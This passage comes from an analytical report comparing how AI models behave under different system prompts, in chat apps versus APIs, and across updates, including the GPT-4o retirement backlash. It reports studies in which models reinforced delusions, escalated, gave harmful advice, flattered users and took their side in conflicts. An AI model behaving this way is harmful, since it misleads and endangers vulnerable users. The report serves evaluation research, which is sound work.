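The New York Times got better evidence about Grok because xAI had published its system prompts. According to The Decoder, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it named the left. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. If the API served the same weights throughout, any differences beyond chance variation must have come from the prompts.

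The overall shift is less certain than the individual examples. By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025). If that means 21 and 14 questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten even if each answer was equally likely to move either way. The pattern by topic is more informative than the count, because answers about government and the economy moved right, while most of those that moved left were about social issues. This suggests that the prompts didn't simply push everything in one direction. The reporters could test only the prompts that xAI had published, so their results can't confirm what the company said about the unauthorized line in May or the old instructions in July.

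Outsiders could have checked more of the Claude Code case than anyone seems to have done at the time. The tool runs on the user's computer and sends the effort level and the command to delete old reasoning in each request. A programmer who had recorded those requests since February could have found the March 4 change and the March 26 bug without Anthropic's help. A similar record would not have revealed the misrouting of August 2025, because Anthropic's systems chose the server after the request had left the user's computer.

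## Does the same model behave differently in the app and through the API?

When Claude Code had problems in spring 2026, customers who called the same model through the API had no trouble. This was Anthropic's best evidence that the model wasn't the cause. Other researchers have given the same prompts to a chat app and to the API endpoint with the matching name. The two often behaved differently, even when neither service was known to be faulty.

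### Delusional conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily OpenAI's models go along with delusions and conspiracy theories. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench. In one, the user has slept two hours and thinks the elevators are responding to their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it. The study ran each opening message on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants pasted every message into ChatGPT by hand.

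Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply. They looked for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the human graders' average total per reply, with standard errors in parentheses.

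| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative behavior, API** | 12.70 (1.48) | 1.95 (0.65) | −10.75 |
| **Negative behavior, app** | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.26 (0.42) | −5.14 |
| **Positive behavior, API** | 0.29 (0.07) | 5.05 (0.80) | +4.76 |
| **Positive behavior, app** | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.22 (0.66) | +0.83 |

GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much negative behavior through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API than in the app, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the app, GPT-4o showed more than three times as much negative behavior as GPT-5.

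Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the negative behavior score by 10.75 points through the API and 5.14 points in the app, a difference of 5.61 points. If the four averages are independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference is about 1.4 to 9.8, so the effect of changing the model, measured in points, probably depends on the type of access. In percentage terms, the score fell by 85 percent through the API and 69 percent in the app, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

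The interaction for positive behavior is −3.93 and is clear on either scale. Someone who tested only through the API would conclude that GPT-5 did 17 times as much as GPT-4o to steer a troubled user toward safety. In the app, GPT-5 did only about a third more, and that difference could be due to chance. Referrals to outside help differed most, with GPT-4o scoring 0.02 through the API and 0.81 in the app, where GPT-5 scored 0.85.

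At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much less in the app than through the API, but the gap narrowed as the conversations went on and had closed after turn 15. A test of one or two messages would have made the app look safer than it was in longer conversations.

### How much the grades can support

The two human graders agreed only moderately. Their scores for individual behaviors, compared reply by reply, had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.52 for the totals of positive and negative behavior. The graders mostly agreed about referrals to help (0.68), but much less about sycophancy (0.21) and hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09). The totals are therefore safer to use than most of the separate scores.

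Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, and each average in the table covers 280 replies. A shared bias would be more serious. The graders' notes compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 by name, so at least some graders knew which model they were grading and may have expected GPT-4o to do badly. GPT-5 graded from the transcripts alone, and its grades showed the same overall pattern. Its grades might favor replies like its own, but that wouldn't easily explain why GPT-4o did better in the app than through the API.

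The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation. Each message depends on the reply before it, so a conversation that starts badly tends to continue badly, and its 20 turns aren't 20 separate tests. Kirgis and colleagues rightly treat each conversation as one observation when they calculate their standard errors, which leaves 14 observations per cell. Five of the 14 scenarios involve mania or psychosis, five involve conspiracy theories, and the other four each cover a different topic. In the app, GPT-4o showed more negative than positive behavior in all five conspiracy conversations, but more positive than negative behavior in three of the five about mania or psychosis. With a different mix of topics, the gap between app and API could have been much larger or smaller.

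### Was GPT-4o writing GPT-4o's replies?

The comparison assumes that each API endpoint serves the same model as the app. In its documentation, OpenAI describes `gpt-5-chat-latest` as pointing to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, which supports the assumption for GPT-5. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the app and API versions could still differ in training, compression, system prompts, safety filters or routing.

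Routing is a particular problem for the GPT-4o results because GPT-5 may have written some of the replies that the study counts as GPT-4o's. In early October 2025, around the time of the API tests, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* confirms that the company rerouted such conversations from other models.

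That could account for the whole difference. Suppose GPT-4o behaved as badly in the app as through the API, but GPT-5 wrote half of the app's replies. The average negative score would be (12.70 + 2.26)/2 = 7.48, close to the observed 7.40.

Some details fit this explanation. GPT-4o did best in the app on mania and psychosis, where a router that detects distress would be most likely to switch models. One grader also remarked that a GPT-4o conversation in the app seemed more like GPT-5. But a router should switch models more often as a conversation gets worse, and GPT-4o's advantage in the app shrank as conversations went on. A system prompt that lost influence as the conversation grew would better explain this decline. The new routing also may not have begun when the research assistants held the app conversations.

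OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so a researcher could repeat a conversation and ask after each sensitive message. If GPT-5 was answering, the difference between the app and the API would still come from the deployment context, because the router is part of it. But the study would then not be evidence that GPT-4o itself behaved better in the app.

### The endpoint that reversed in two months

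Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October API results with Spiral-Bench's original run in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release. They used the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5's grades for both dates. In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. Human graders also found more positive than negative behavior in October, but only by 2.6 to 1, so the size of the reversal depends partly on the grader.

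A change in the test is an unlikely cause, because the GPT-4o endpoint was tested at the same times as a control and its scores hardly changed. If the simulated user had become calmer or the grading more lenient, GPT-4o should have improved too. Sending the October requests through OpenRouter could also have affected the scores. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after finding that some of its results differed from those of the providers' own endpoints by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. But GPT-4o's October requests also went through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter could explain the result only if it changed GPT-5's behavior drastically and GPT-4o's hardly at all.

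ChatGPT's new routing probably isn't the cause either, since nothing indicates that it applies to API requests. In the app, though, routing could change between two tests even without a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as when users switch models.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI replaced the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations* compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant with one launched on October 3. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, and reports that this reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The endpoint is an alias, so requests sent after the update probably reached the new version. The tests took place in "early October,"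 so it is not certain which version they reached.

The update seems to have changed other behavior much less. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable answers to difficult prompts about threatening harassment rose from 65.3 to 70.6 percent, while the share for extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent. Someone monitoring the endpoint with questions about extremism might have missed the update.

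Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a dramatic change in a model whose version stayed the same, but probably only the name did, as with `deepseek-chat`. OpenAI announced the update on X, though the post that CIOL quotes describes ChatGPT and doesn't mention the API. A researcher who used the endpoint in both months without seeing that post would have had no reason to expect a new model.

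### Taking the user's side

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) mostly found more sycophancy in apps than through APIs, so the GPT-4o results may not mean that apps are generally safer. They tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, they used GPT-4o to grade whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's framing of the situation.

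The test for moral sycophancy used another 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the other side. The models had to give a one-word verdict, and clearing the narrator both times counted as sycophantic. Klem and Peters sent each prompt once through the API and three times through the app, always in a new conversation. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic results, first for the API and then for the app.

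| Measure, API → app | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the author | 96.2 → 96.4 | 81.5 → 92.7 | 74.4 → 89.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| Softens criticism | 74.8 → 92.3 | 33.1 → 64.3 | 39.4 → 60.6 | 40.3 → 45.9 |
| Accepts the framing | 62.8 → 92.7 | 44.9 → 59.9 | 63.4 → 58.9 | 62.0 → 63.1 |
| Takes both sides | 20.4 → 44.6 | 22.1 → 38.3 | 11.1 → 20.9 | 82.3 → 43.0 |

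Sycophancy was clearly higher in the app in 11 of the 16 comparisons and clearly lower in two. The largest interaction is in the bottom row, where moving from the API to the app raised ChatGPT's rate of taking both sides by 24.2 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 39.3, a difference of 63.5 points. On this measure, DeepSeek looked four times as sycophantic as ChatGPT through the API, but the two were about equal in the apps.

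DeepSeek's 82.3 percent may not all be flattery, though. As in the dispute over prime numbers, a program that always gave the same answer, here "not at fault," would score 100 percent. DeepSeek may default to that verdict when it has to answer in one word through the API. On the three measures where it could write freely, its app and API scores differed by less than six points.

Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's development in China may help explain the reversal, because Chinese culture places more emphasis on social harmony. But DeepSeek developed both the model and the app, so its cultural setting can't explain the difference between them unless the company also set up the app differently in some way.

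They also suggest that the Western apps may contain instructions to be warm, which would encourage sycophancy. That is plausible, but *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored as more hostile on psychological questionnaires in the app than through the API. Questionnaires written for people may not mean much when a model answers them, but a warmer prompt would be unlikely to raise hostility.

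GPT-4o's grading is a weakness here too. Among replies where two human graders agreed, they judged that 30.1 percent accepted the framing, while GPT-4o put the figure at 51.8 percent. The levels in the top three rows are therefore probably too high. The differences between app and API could still be right if GPT-4o made the same mistakes on both, but app replies can look quite different from API replies. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that 39.1 percent of GPT-5.3's API answers on one safety test contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5 percent in the app. The bottom row doesn't have this problem because it counts verdicts, which need no grader.

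### Can an outsider rebuild the app?

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried to find out where such differences come from. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, including 100 of the two-sided Reddit conflicts. They submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so an update between the two tests can't explain their results.

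They too found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash took both sides more often in the app. But the rate for GPT-5.3 fell slightly, from 32.4 to 29.4 percent, whereas Klem and Peters had seen it more than double. Both studies used the same API endpoint, and sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement. Klem and Peters allowed only two verdicts, while Wang and colleagues also allowed the verdict that everyone was at fault. Wang's team also used ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, which may behave differently from other plans. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested them.

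Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to their API requests. If the system prompt caused the gap, the middle column below should match the last one. The figures are the percentages of conflicts in which the model took both sides.

| Model | API | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2 | 26.6 | 24.4 |
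| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2 | 44.1 | 33.2 |

The prompt brought GPT-5.4 close to its behavior in the app. It made Gemini more sycophantic than it is in the app, and moved GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus further from their app behavior. Across all benchmarks, it reduced the average gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might narrow the gap more. Wang's team also varied the sampling settings on two benchmarks and found no significant effect on accuracy.

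The remaining possible causes are undisclosed instructions, filters, serving software and different weights. Neither Wang and colleagues nor anyone else in these studies could verify that the app and the API served the same weights. When Scarso and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups, it refused all 15 times on the web and gave a score of 25 all 20 times through the API. An instruction or a filter on the web could produce that result, but so could a slightly different version of the model.

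Even a match between app and API may not last. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same claim an average of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later the API average was still 75.0, but on the web the model answered zero in 13 of 15 runs. In one of the other two it answered 40 and then added a zero. Something had probably changed on the web side, but xAI could have changed either the software or the weights behind the model's name. OpenAI sometimes changes the app and API together. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that it did this when it updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026. A researcher who compared the app before that date with the API after it would be comparing two versions of the model.

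### Judging a deployed system from API tests

These studies show that an API test can be a poor guide to how an app behaves, even without assuming that both use the same weights. Either the test measured a different model, or the context changed what the same model did. The assumption matters only for deciding which of these happened, and so whether replacing the model would help.

An evaluator can't fix the problem by adding a standard correction to API scores, because the direction of the gap varies. It can even change when someone switches on a single feature. Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 with and without web search on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Accuracy was:

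| | API | App | App minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search off** | 88.5% | 85.9% | −2.6 |
| **Search on** | 80.6% | 84.4% | +3.8 |

The interaction is 6.4 points, larger than either gap. Some of the disagreement between app and API is the model's usual randomness. With search off, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3 percent of the time, two app answers 8.2 percent, and an API answer and an app answer 10.3 percent.

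Someone who uses API scores to choose a model for the app can also end up with the worse one. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the app. Across their nine benchmarks, the correlation between app and API rankings of the seven systems averaged only 0.52.

Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT responds to its users should therefore test the app rather than the API. This is slower, and a provider's terms may restrict automated use of its app. Wang's team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours.

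The insurer's customers use a claims assistant with its own prompt, documents and tools, so tests of ChatGPT or of the API without a system prompt could mislead the insurer about how its assistant behaves. It should run its stored conversations through the complete assistant, including some as long as its longest real ones, because GPT-4o's better behavior in the app had disappeared by the end of 20 turns.

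## What did the replacement and retirement of GPT-4o show?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Thousands of users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and six months later it withdrew the model again. Most of the evidence from this episode came from users, whereas researchers who compare an app with an API send both the same questions and look only at the answers. Users' habits and expectations stayed much the same when the model changed, so the episode is evidence about how people react to a replacement as well as how the two models differ.

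### Removed, restored and retired

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). According to the August 7 release notes, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Users got no notice period, and their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. The old models remained available through the API.

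The next day, Altman wrote that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. It first came back behind a setting for "legacy" models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*, and on August 12 OpenAI added it to the model menu for all paying users.

Accounts differ on whether GPT-4o became the default model again when OpenAI restored it for paying users. Keeman and Keeman (2026) write in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that it did, and VentureBeat's headline was "OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users." OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* say "4o is back in the model picker for all paid users by default." Here "by default" means that GPT-4o appeared in the menu without the user having to change a setting. GPT-5 still answered anyone who didn't choose a model, and people on the free plan didn't get GPT-4o back.

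Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew the model again. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, fifteen days later. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand among those who could select the model, because free users couldn't. For example, if one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. In May, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5.

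Sources also disagree about when GPT-4o left the API, mainly because several versions shared the name. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gives February 16 for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API's alias for the version in ChatGPT, and says other variants would stay. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives February 17. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its Azure cloud, set its own date, mentioned in the replies to Patel's (2026) *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*. Some business customers kept GPT-4o longer inside Custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that customers build, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

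| Where GPT-4o was available | End date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | February 13, 2026 |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest`, OpenAI's API | February 17, 2026 |
| Standard deployments on Azure | March 31, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | April 3, 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot, OpenAI's API | October 23, 2026 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots, OpenAI's API | January 14, 2027 |

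OpenAI also said in its January notice that nothing was changing in the API "at this time." That was true of the dated snapshots, but OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT four days after it retired GPT-4o from the app, on a schedule it had set in November.

### What else changed that day

After the switch, ChatGPT ran on new weights and used a router to choose a model for each message. Users also lost their menu of older models, and they knew it. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman said the router had been out of action for part of the first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer. Someone who complained on August 7 and again on August 20 had therefore used at least two versions of the service under the name GPT-5.

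People had also adapted to GPT-4o. They had learned which prompts worked, and some had built up months of stored memory, so even a better model could seem worse in its first week. In the image-generator experiment by Jahani and Manning's team, about half the gain from a better model appeared only once people had adapted their prompts to it.

Researchers could separate these effects by showing unlabeled replies from both models to longtime users and to people who had never used ChatGPT. If both groups preferred GPT-4o's replies, the preference would come from the models' differences, but if only the longtime users did, it would come largely from what they were used to. The published studies instead either count posts by people who knew about the swap or score replies without involving users.

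### What people said they had lost

One Reddit user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a better coding model. To see how common such reliance was, Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, published on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers coded every post. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, for example as a partner in a creative business. About 27 percent described an attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6 percent described both. About 59 percent fit none of the study's ten categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few frequent posters could have shifted these percentages considerably.

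Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. One user complained, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts with more forceful language about lost choice did tend to use the language of rights, but the study measured both with word lists. People who complain that a company took away their choice will naturally mention their rights, so the association is weak evidence that one caused the other.

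Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. (A post could have two reasons.) Among posts that made a demand, calls for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions (46 percent) were slightly more common than calls for access to GPT-4o (42 percent). About a fifth included objections to interventions such as the routing of sensitive conversations to other models.

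A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. So far Wu has checked only the categories for reasons, on 200 posts, where one human coder agreed moderately well with a majority of five models. The categories for demands haven't been checked this way, so the order of the top two could easily change. Both studies also started from a hashtag that people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use, so they can show what the protesters cared about but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

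Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, treats the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as a natural experiment and covers only the first 48 hours. Naito argues that a longer study would have mixed reactions to several versions, because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without documenting it. The sample was 150 posts, mostly from X. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78 percent expressed attachment, compared with 38 percent of the 76 English posts. Naito attributes the difference to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture.

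Each post got a single category, and almost a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes or otherwise unclassifiable. Without the unclassifiable posts, the figures are 91 and 56 percent, so the gap remains. The cultural explanation is less certain. Both groups lost the same model on the same days, but GPT-5's tone may have differed from GPT-4o's more in Japanese than in English, and Naito didn't compare the models' answers. The coding is also less reliable than reported. Naito and the second coder, GPT-5, disagreed on 27 posts, which is 82 percent raw agreement. Naito also reports 0.82 for a statistic that is supposed to correct for chance agreement, but the published totals give about 0.70.

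*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) avoids the hashtag problem by starting from 668,063 posts on 20 Reddit forums about AI. The researchers classified the sentiment of posts that named a single model and compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release. The share of negative posts about OpenAI had already been rising for years, by about 0.12 points a week, but that trend would explain only about 3 of the 10 points even if the periods were half a year long.

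The shift was real, at least on Reddit, but that doesn't show that GPT-5's answers caused it. The complaints that grew most included removed features as well as worse performance, and sentiment fell further after DeepSeek released R1, which didn't replace anything people were attached to. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of that drop to outages, and GPT-5 also had a technical problem, a broken router. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, but the period before it, used for comparison, included the backlash, and anger tends to fade anyway.

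In the same study, posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the largest jump for any topic in the data, because the company had demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't yet use. At the time, most users were not discussing the warmth that users later described as irreplaceable.

### Had empathy fallen?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this without any users. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten fixed user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. The researchers ran each one five times through the API on GPT-4o, on the reasoning model o4-mini and on GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. An automated grader scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. These are three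 of its six measures:

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be chance, but they are estimated fairly precisely. If the 70 conversations per model count as independent, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5-mini's score minus GPT-4o's runs from about −0.13 to +0.33, so a large fall in whatever the grader measured is unlikely.

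The other two measures did change. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting danger. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. Each figure comes from only five runs. GPT-5-mini also gave advice more readily, and the grader deducted points when that advice should have come from a professional. In the panic-attack scenario, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. GPT-5-mini may have lost some of those points for answers that a user would have found more helpful.

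Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy didn't change, but their data support a narrower claim. GPT-5-mini isn't the model that replaced GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users, and the GPT-4o in the API wasn't the late version they had been using. The system prompt told every model to "be warm," which could have hidden differences in how warm the models are without that instruction. Every average was close to 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room to separate good replies from memorable ones. The grader is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked it against human ratings.

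Keeman and Keeman attribute the protest to GPT-4o being less consistent and users remembering its best moments. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini, whose scores varied most, attracted no similar following. They answer that few consumers talked with o4-mini. That may be true, but it also means the scores can't be used to test their explanation.

### The users' case

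Set beside the evidence, the complaints hold up unevenly:

| What users said | What the evidence adds |
|---|---|
| The new model had less empathy | Scores were nearly equal for GPT-5-mini, under a prompt asking for warmth |
| It was colder | OpenAI changed GPT-5 after users found it "too reserved and professional" |
| It was worse at creative work | No study here tested this; OpenAI later said it had strengthened creative support |
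| It was unreliable | The router failed on the first day |
| GPT-4o was the one that listened | In tests it missed more crises, but it overstepped less with advice |
| OpenAI took away their choice | The release notes confirm it |

The complaint of coldness has the best support. It is compatible with the empathy result, because a reply can score 9 for recognizing what a person is feeling and still sound impersonal. OpenAI described the warmth it added on August 15 as small acknowledgments such as "Good question," and reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests.

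Tests of replies also miss the harm that the change itself can cause, even if the replacement is safer in every respect. A scripted conversation starts with no shared history and ends after ten messages, whereas a person who had written a novel with GPT-4o lost a way of working that had taken months to develop. In Wu's data, 63 percent of the posts that mentioned personal support or shared history also mentioned trust or a relationship, so for many people the model's usefulness was hard to separate from their personal connection to it. Willison cites Professor Casey Fiesler, who called the issue ethically complicated. A chatbot should perhaps be more careful with life advice, but people who already rely on it for that advice can be hurt when it disappears without warning.

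Users' attachment to GPT-4o isn't good evidence that it was good for them. OpenAI had conceded that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and the April 2025 update had shown that people can like flattery that harms them. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 encouraged delusions much less. A model can be risky for some users, and removing it overnight can also be dangerous for them, which is a reason to withdraw it slowly and offer them help.

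Private subscribers lost GPT-4o on February 13, while some business customers kept it for another seven weeks. Those customers are a poor control for measuring the harm of withdrawal, because they used the model at work. OpenAI could have measured the harm much better by randomly extending access for some subscribers by a month, then asking those who kept the model and those who lost it how they were doing.

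### When the old version is gone

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could run a new test on the March version of GPT-4 because OpenAI still served it. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run new tests on the version of GPT-4o that people protested to keep.

That version never had a public dated snapshot. On March 27, 2025, OpenAI put an updated GPT-4o into ChatGPT and into the API as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks." Wu found that it hadn't done so. The newest snapshot dates from November 20, 2024, and OpenAI's log lists updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o in January and March 2025, besides the April one that it withdrew. A researcher who tests the November snapshot today is therefore using a model at least two updates older than the one in the protests. Until February 17, 2026, anyone with an API account could have tested a much closer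 version. Now only saved answers from it remain, so researchers can't ask it new questions.

OpenAI is retiring all three models that Keeman and Keeman compared, within about a year of the protest their paper was meant to explain. o4-mini was due to leave the API on October 23, 2026, GPT-5-mini will follow on December 11, and the last GPT-4o snapshots will go on January 14, 2027. OpenAI says its sales team may in some cases be able to sell developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

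Retirement also affects studies that used the retired models to classify or grade text. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, which shuts down on the same day in January. Klem and Peters graded sycophancy with GPT-4o, and Liu's puzzling experiment used the August 2024 snapshot as its judge. After the January shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat these studies with the original models through OpenAI's standard API.

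Deployers can compare the old and new models only until the old one is retired. If the insurer's assistant runs on the November 2024 snapshot, the insurer should run its stored conversations through both models now, several times each, and keep all the results. OpenAI also recommends comparing the two before switching. When a customer claims in February that the assistant used to get burst pipes right, the insurer will have only those results to check.

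### Weights in storage

A company can preserve a retired model by keeping its weight files. Anthropic made the clearest promise to do this on November 4, 2025 (the date is from Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*). It committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but points out the risk of tying the weights to one company's survival, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

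The promise covers storage but gives researchers no right to use the stored models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retiring models. The company made an exception for Opus 3, retired in January 2026, because the model was popular, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic's reason is that costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available. Its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* mentions someday making past models public again in some form but gives no date.

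In its deprecation policy, OpenAI doesn't promise to keep the weights of retired models. It may well keep them, but outside researchers can't plan a study around that. On August 5, 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloaded them can rerun experiments on those models, whatever OpenAI later withdraws. Of these arrangements, only publishing the weights gives researchers a comparison that the provider can't take away, and providers are unlikely to do that for their best closed models.

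Occasional access to a retired model would cost much less than permanent service. A provider could load the model for a week each year and run researchers' prompts without releasing the weights. But it would also need to keep the system prompt, memory features and routing rules of the time to reproduce what ChatGPT's users had.

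## What does it mean when a problem survives an update?

Suppose the insurer's provider releases a new model, and the claims assistant still wrongly denies cover as often as before. The insurer's prompt didn't change, so it may be the cause, but the new model may also have inherited the fault from the old one. It would be reasonable to blame the prompt if the two models had nothing in common, but successive versions from one provider often share pre-trained weights, training examples and reward signals, and the company's commercial aims usually stay the same too.

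How much the insurer learns depends on how often a fault in the weights would survive the change. Suppose, using invented figures, that it initially considers the prompt and the weights equally likely to be the cause. If the prompt is the cause, the false denials have a 95 percent chance of continuing under any new model. If the weights are the cause, that chance is 70 percent after an update from the same provider and 30 percent after a switch to a model that another company trained independently. If the denials survive the update, the probability that the prompt is the cause rises only from 50 to 58 percent, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58. If they survive the switch, it rises to 76 percent.

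A fault can also shrink without disappearing, as sycophancy did between GPT-4o and GPT-5 when Kirgis and colleagues tested them in the ChatGPT app. If false denials fall from 12 to 5 percent when only the weights change, the old weights helped cause the seven percentage points that disappeared. The remaining five points could come from the weights, the prompt or both.

### Inherited faults

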